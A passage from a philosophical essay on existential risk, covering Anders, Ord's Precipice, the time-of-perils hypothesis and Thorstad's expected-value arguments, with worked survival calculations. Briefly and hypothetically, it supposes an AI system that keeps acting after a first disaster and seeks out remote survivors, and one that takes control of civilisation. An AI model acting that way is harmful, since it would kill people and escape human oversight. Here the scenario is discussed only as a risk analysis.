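Leslie, however, devised an example that shows the limits of this reply. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, since otherwise he would be dead, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Survival can therefore be evidence that a danger was smaller than it looked, though philosophers dispute how far the example applies to humanity.

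In any case, the reply misses Torres's argument. Torres's evidence that nuclear war is survivable comes from research on fallout, smoke and food. Torres doesn't infer this from the fact that people are alive, because no such war has taken place. Researchers can study such a war without one happening, so they could have found that it would kill everyone. The survivors' problem applies to the argument that deterrence must be safe because it has worked since 1945, but not to calculations of how fast soot falls out of the sky.

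The difference in mechanism is a better reason to doubt the comparison. People in remote places have a good chance of surviving a nuclear war because nobody is aiming at them and the smoke eventually clears. An AI system that went on acting after the first disaster might look for them, or might change the climate permanently, as in the industrial-gas scenario that Vermeer's team considered, so distance would protect them much less. This doesn't show that either outcome is likely. The Sienickis accept that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the process and why no scattered group would survive it. Russell could not explain the second point in 1954, and Torres is right to ask people who warn about AI for an explanation.

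## Whether the danger can ever pass

Russell ended his 1954 broadcast by offering his listeners a new paradise if they chose well, as though one good choice could make humanity permanently safe. Anders thought people would never be safe again, however well they chose. Many researchers on existential risk hope Russell was right, and the value they place on preventing extinction depends heavily on whether the danger can pass.

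### Why Anders thought the danger was permanent

In the *Commandments*, Anders thought the danger would remain even if governments did what campaigners hoped for in the 1950s and stopped testing bombs, then stopped making them, and finally destroyed the ones they had. People would still know how to build more. In an age of mass production, he argued, a single object matters less than its design, and nobody can destroy a design. He compared blueprints to Plato's ideas, the eternal patterns that physical things copy. People could therefore hold off the danger only by "daily repeated acts", which they would have to continue for ever. Sartre had also described a choice that humanity renews every day, but he welcomed it as a kind of freedom.

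Anders named this condition in "Theses for the Atomic Age", which he wrote for students after a seminar in Berlin in 1959 (reprinted in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, Anders, 2019). He called the age that began at Hiroshima the last age, even if it lasted forever, because people can now extinguish themselves and he thought only their extinction could change that. He distinguished this "time of the end" from the "end of time", the catastrophe itself. Since the first could turn into the second at any moment, he thought the task was to make the time of the end endless. Dries and Walker (2023) explain in *Endzeitstimmungsbild* that Anders saw the time since 1945 as a reprieve, which people can prolong but never turn into anything else.

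In another Cold War essay, translated into English as *Apocalypse without Kingdom* (Anders, 2019), he compared people living with the bomb to the first Christians, who had expected Christ to return within their lifetimes and had to explain, as the years passed, why he had not. Anders feared that people living with the bomb would make the opposite mistake and take each quiet year as proof that the catastrophe was not coming. They would say that the danger had been greatest at the start, when only one country had the bomb and nobody had any experience with it, and that humanity had already passed the exam. He answered that the catastrophe could still happen even though it had not happened yet.

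His premise about knowledge is weaker than it looks. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers, who had learned much of their craft from one another rather than from documents. If a generation of designers retired without successors, this part of the knowledge would disappear. Something similar happened with a secret material, code-named Fogbank, used in an American warhead. When the government wanted to make more in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records and that most of the people who knew the process had left.

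The Americans did make Fogbank again, which supports Anders on the main point, but it took them years. In a world without bombs, factories or practised designers, there would be many days when nobody could start a nuclear war, although Anders wrote that there would be none. If a country began to rearm, others might notice. Schell found some hope in this. In *The Abolition* (1984), he accepted that the knowledge would remain, but suggested that the ability to rebuild an arsenal might deter attackers well enough for countries to give up their arsenals.

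Jaspers agreed with Anders that disarmament would not end the danger, but they agreed on little else about the bomb. In the "Theses", Anders attacked Jaspers by name for treating it as a protection against totalitarian rule. Anders argued, among other things, that totalitarian regimes had already changed and would change further, whereas a nuclear war would rule out any further change. Because he regarded tyranny as temporary and the bomb as permanent, he thought it foolish to rely on the bomb to prevent tyranny.

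Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, finds a contradiction in Anders's claim that the atomic age is the "end of history", after which nothing fundamentally new can happen. Anders had discovered that an ordinary historical event, the invention of a weapon, could transform the basic conditions of human life, including people's relation to time. If one event could do this in 1945, it is hard to see why a later one could not, but Anders refused to accept this implication.

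Anders made an exception because people do not unlearn what they know. But a later event could end the danger without making anyone forget. If people one day lived on many distant planets, they might still know how to build every weapon ever invented but be unable to kill everyone with any of them. Anders ruled out forgetting as a way out of the time of the end, and he seems to have assumed that there were no other ways.

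Anders also moved too quickly from what people can do to how much danger they are in. Sidgwick's example, universal childlessness, is just as permanent a possibility as the one Anders described, but it frightens almost nobody. The danger depends on how likely people are to act on the possibility, and that likelihood can change.

### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Sagan imagined that on many worlds life appears, then intelligence, then a science that can save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations limit what they do with it and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish (quoted in Thorstad 2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*). "The time of perils" has since become the name of the hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

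Parfit held a similar view. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live during "the hinge of history" and that humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" if people act wisely over the next few centuries (quoted in MacAskill, 2020, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*).

Ord calls the dangerous period the Precipice. He dates its beginning to the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the day Anders chose. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not mean extinction, at 1 in 6 over the next century. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence.

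Ord expects the Precipice to last a few centuries at most, partly because humanity could not survive such a high risk for much longer. People will either bring the risk down or suffer the catastrophe, and this reasoning doesn't show which will happen. He thinks the period could end well because people cause most of the risk themselves and so could stop. He compares humanity with an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than her judgement, and hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and prudence as a civilisation.

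### How fast the risk would have to fall

If the chance of extinction in each period is always *p*, the chance of surviving *t* periods is (1 − *p*)^*t*, the same formula as for several holders of a weapon, with periods in place of holders. For any *p* above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as *t* grows. If Ord's estimate of one in six a century is treated entirely as extinction risk, humanity has about a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in 80 million of lasting a hundred.

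Spread evenly over the century, a one-in-six risk is about 1 in 200,000 a day. Anders's daily refusals could therefore succeed on almost every day and still fail in the end. Humanity would not be safe for ever even if people caused no risk, because Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 a century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving another million years.

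The result is very different if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it is one in six this century and halves each century after that. The chance that humanity never dies out is then the product of the chances of surviving each century, 5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 and so on, which comes to about 70 per cent.

But even if the risk per century falls towards zero, extinction can still be certain eventually. If the risk is one in six this century, then one in seven, then one in eight, the chance of surviving *t* centuries is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 and so on, which simplifies to 5/(5 + *t*). That is one in three after ten centuries and about half a per cent after a thousand, and it approaches zero as the centuries pass. Humanity has a chance of lasting for ever only if the sum of all its future risks is finite. The halving risks add up to one third, but 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 and so on grows without limit.

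Someone who knew only how long humanity had survived the danger could arrive at the slowly falling series. The French mathematician Laplace proposed a rule under which such a person, after *n* safe periods, should put the chance of disaster in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). That is one in six after four safe centuries, one in seven after five, and so on. Each safe century makes the next look safer but never makes permanent survival likely, so Anders was right that survival so far does not prove that the exam is over.

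Anders and Ord could agree that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons is permanent and that the risk will never be exactly zero. They disagree about whether the risk can fall fast enough to leave humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. Anders's argument does not settle this, because an endless series of risks can have a finite sum even if each one is above zero.

It is hard to see how the sum could be finite, though, if people keep inventing new ways to kill everyone. Suppose each century brings one new danger, which carries a one-in-six risk at first and half as much in each later century as people learn to control it. Because new dangers keep arriving, the total risk settles at about 30 per cent a century, even though people eventually master each one. To be safe, humanity would have to stop making such discoveries or become much better at controlling them from the start.

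### Why a high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

The philosopher David Thorstad used a similar calculation to challenge the claim that preventing extinction is far more valuable than anything else people could do. In the simplest model, which Thorstad takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Each century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is therefore *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + …, which equals *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

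Suppose someone can remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk, *r*, but cannot affect later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* multiplied by *v*/*r*, or *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk.

Halving a 20 per cent risk, for example, raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2 per cent risk also gains half a century, because it raises the chance by only one point but survival is then worth fifty centuries. Removing the whole of this century's risk would gain only one century, which is a great deal but far less than the millions of years that writers on the subject often have in mind.

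A high risk weakens the case for prevention even more if people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent gains a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent gains half a century. The problem remains even if later centuries are better or more populous. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth nearly 50,000 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only four and a half times if it is 20 per cent. If someone argues that prevention matters because the future is vast, and that it is urgent because the risk is very high, her own estimate of the risk makes that vast future unlikely.

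Thorstad later published a version of the argument in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. People can't lower the risk by noticing that a low risk would make their work more valuable, although the headline of his university's announcement, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023), makes the argument sound like a reason for optimism.

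The result also doesn't affect the most ordinary reason for prevention, which is that people alive now would die. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk of killing eight billion people prevents 160 million expected deaths, while removing a tenth of a 2 per cent risk prevents 16 million, so a higher risk makes this reason stronger. Thorstad disputes the further claim that prevention has astronomical value because of the people who might live later.

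Defenders of that claim can reply that some measures would reduce the risk in later centuries too, but the value of doing so becomes enormous only if the risk falls to nearly nothing, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, removing a tenth of it in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century. Removing nine-tenths gains 45 centuries, and removing 99.9 per cent gains almost 5,000.

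Thorstad accepts that this hypothesis could rescue the claim. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the perils and 1 in 10,000 afterwards. If the perils last two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If they last 20 centuries, it is worth three centuries. If they last 50, it is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety. If the later risk is 1 in 1,000 instead, the value is only 16 centuries even when the perils last just two.

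If the perilous period is short, a high risk strengthens the case for prevention. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 1 in 1,000 per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries when the risk in each perilous century is 20 per cent, but only about two when it is 2 per cent. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth 0.4 centuries at the higher risk and 1.4 at the lower. Believing the risk is high is therefore a good reason to value prevention for the sake of the distant future only if one also believes the danger will soon pass.

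### Reasons to expect safety

Sagan and Ord hoped that people would become wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. For example, a united world's government that cared about everyone, instead of only the 5 per cent of people in its own country, would have 20 times as many people to protect, and so perhaps 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks the risk would have to fall by a factor of far more than 20. This probably undervalues unity, since a united world would also have no rival states to fight a nuclear war or race one another to build dangerous machines. But Thorstad is right that hoping for unity is not a reason to expect it.

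He thinks the best argument is an economic one that Leopold Aschenbrenner made in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020). As people become richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk may rise for a long time, but under some conditions it then falls exponentially towards zero, fast enough for the sum of all future risks to be finite.

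The model assumes that consumption creates the risk, as burning fuel causes climate change. Thorstad objects that most people who expect a high risk blame new technology, and that new technology can make safety research dangerous too. For instance, a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but in practice each country would like the others to pay for everyone's safety. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that this assumption may fail. His argument shows how a richer world could become safe and gives some reason to hope that it will.

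Settling other planets is a third possibility, and Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to do it. If each of ten settlements had an independent one-in-six chance of dying out in a century, the chance of all ten dying out in the same century would be about one in 60 million. If the survivors kept founding new settlements, the risk per century could fall fast enough for its sum over all future centuries to be finite. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall (2024) suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer", for which space settlement is an obvious candidate.

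Thorstad agrees that settling space would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these account for very little of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates. The calculation with ten settlements also depends on each one dying out independently of the others. A disease might not spread between planets, but a war could, and so could a machine that set out to kill everyone. People would also have to survive long enough to build settlements that didn't depend on Earth.

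Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that artificial intelligence might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every risk. Such a body might well reduce the risk of war, but it would raise the same worry about tyranny as Bostrom's worldwide surveillance.

Nobody has to be sure that any of these things will happen. A one-in-ten chance that the perils will last two centuries and give way to a risk of 1 in 10,000 is enough to make removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 16 centuries. In an online discussion, Thorstad considered someone who gives the hypothesis a chance of only 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that this makes prevention 100,000 times less valuable than its supporters claim, but he accepted that, on some of their estimates, it could still be ten billion times better than the alternatives. He thinks his argument and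 several others might together bring the figure down to something ordinary. If the conclusion survives a 100,000-fold correction, it probably depends on numbers too large to trust, though it may instead be very secure.

### Whether this generation is unusually important

If the danger will pass within a few centuries, people alive now seem to have an exceptional place in history. MacAskill (2022) doubts that they do. He disputes the claim that the present is the most influential time there will ever be, roughly the time when a given amount of effort can do the most for the long-run future. He argues that the claim is extremely unlikely before one looks at the evidence, and that the evidence is too weak to overcome this initial improbability. He also argues that people's ability to influence events has grown throughout history, so later generations will probably have more of it.

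Suppose there will be 10,000 centuries of human history. Someone who knows nothing else about them should give each a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. To raise her own century's chance to one half, she would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely to appear in the most influential century than in another. But people also know that they live early in any long human history, and soon after the invention of the first weapons that anyone seriously thought could kill everyone. The figure of 10,000 centuries also assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, which is part of what is in dispute.

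In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds important ambiguities in his definition of an influential time. One difficulty is that the most dangerous century need not be the one in which effort achieves most. People might not know how to reduce a terrible risk in their own century, while people in a safer century might be able to prevent a later disaster with little effort.

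The question affects whether people who want to help the long-run future should spend their money now or save it for later generations, as Riley Harris explains in a summary of MacAskill's paper. A dollar invested at 5 per cent a year grows to about $17,000 in 200 years. Extinction would wipe out the savings, but at a risk of one in six a century, humanity has a 69 per cent chance of surviving the two centuries, so the dollar is still worth about $12,000 on average. That is a strong reason to save unless today's opportunities, which include reducing the risk of extinction, are unusually good.

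MacAskill's doubts apply to Parfit much more than to Anders. Anders thought people since 1945 differed from everyone before them, but he never claimed that they mattered more than those who would come after. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, he says the struggle to prevent the end belongs to his contemporaries and to "all who come after us". If the risk never falls, no generation brings humanity to safety, and each is about as important as the next.

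### What one generation can do

Even if this generation is not unusually important, it could lower humanity's chances of survival far more than it could raise them. Humanity's chance of lasting is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the chance of surviving each later one, so if any one of these is zero, the whole product is zero. But making survival certain this century would remove only this century's risk. If the risk of extinction were one in six every century, that would raise the chance of lasting ten centuries from 16 per cent to 19. If the risk started at one in six and was going to halve every century anyway, it would raise the chance of never dying out from 70 per cent to 84.

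Living people can do more by making later centuries safer. They can leave behind fewer weapons, working treaties, and an honest record of the times when war nearly started by accident. All of this would help, but their successors could still break the treaties, rebuild the weapons, or forget what the record was for. Anders was right at least that this would remain possible, even if the chance turns out to be small.

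A generation could come closer to guaranteeing survival by taking the choice away from later generations, perhaps through a surveillance system that nobody could dismantle. Jonas would have had little reason to welcome survival without responsibility, and Bostrom and Ord could count such a system as an existential catastrophe in its own right. The system might also fail, because the people running it could still make a fatal mistake and nobody else could stop them.
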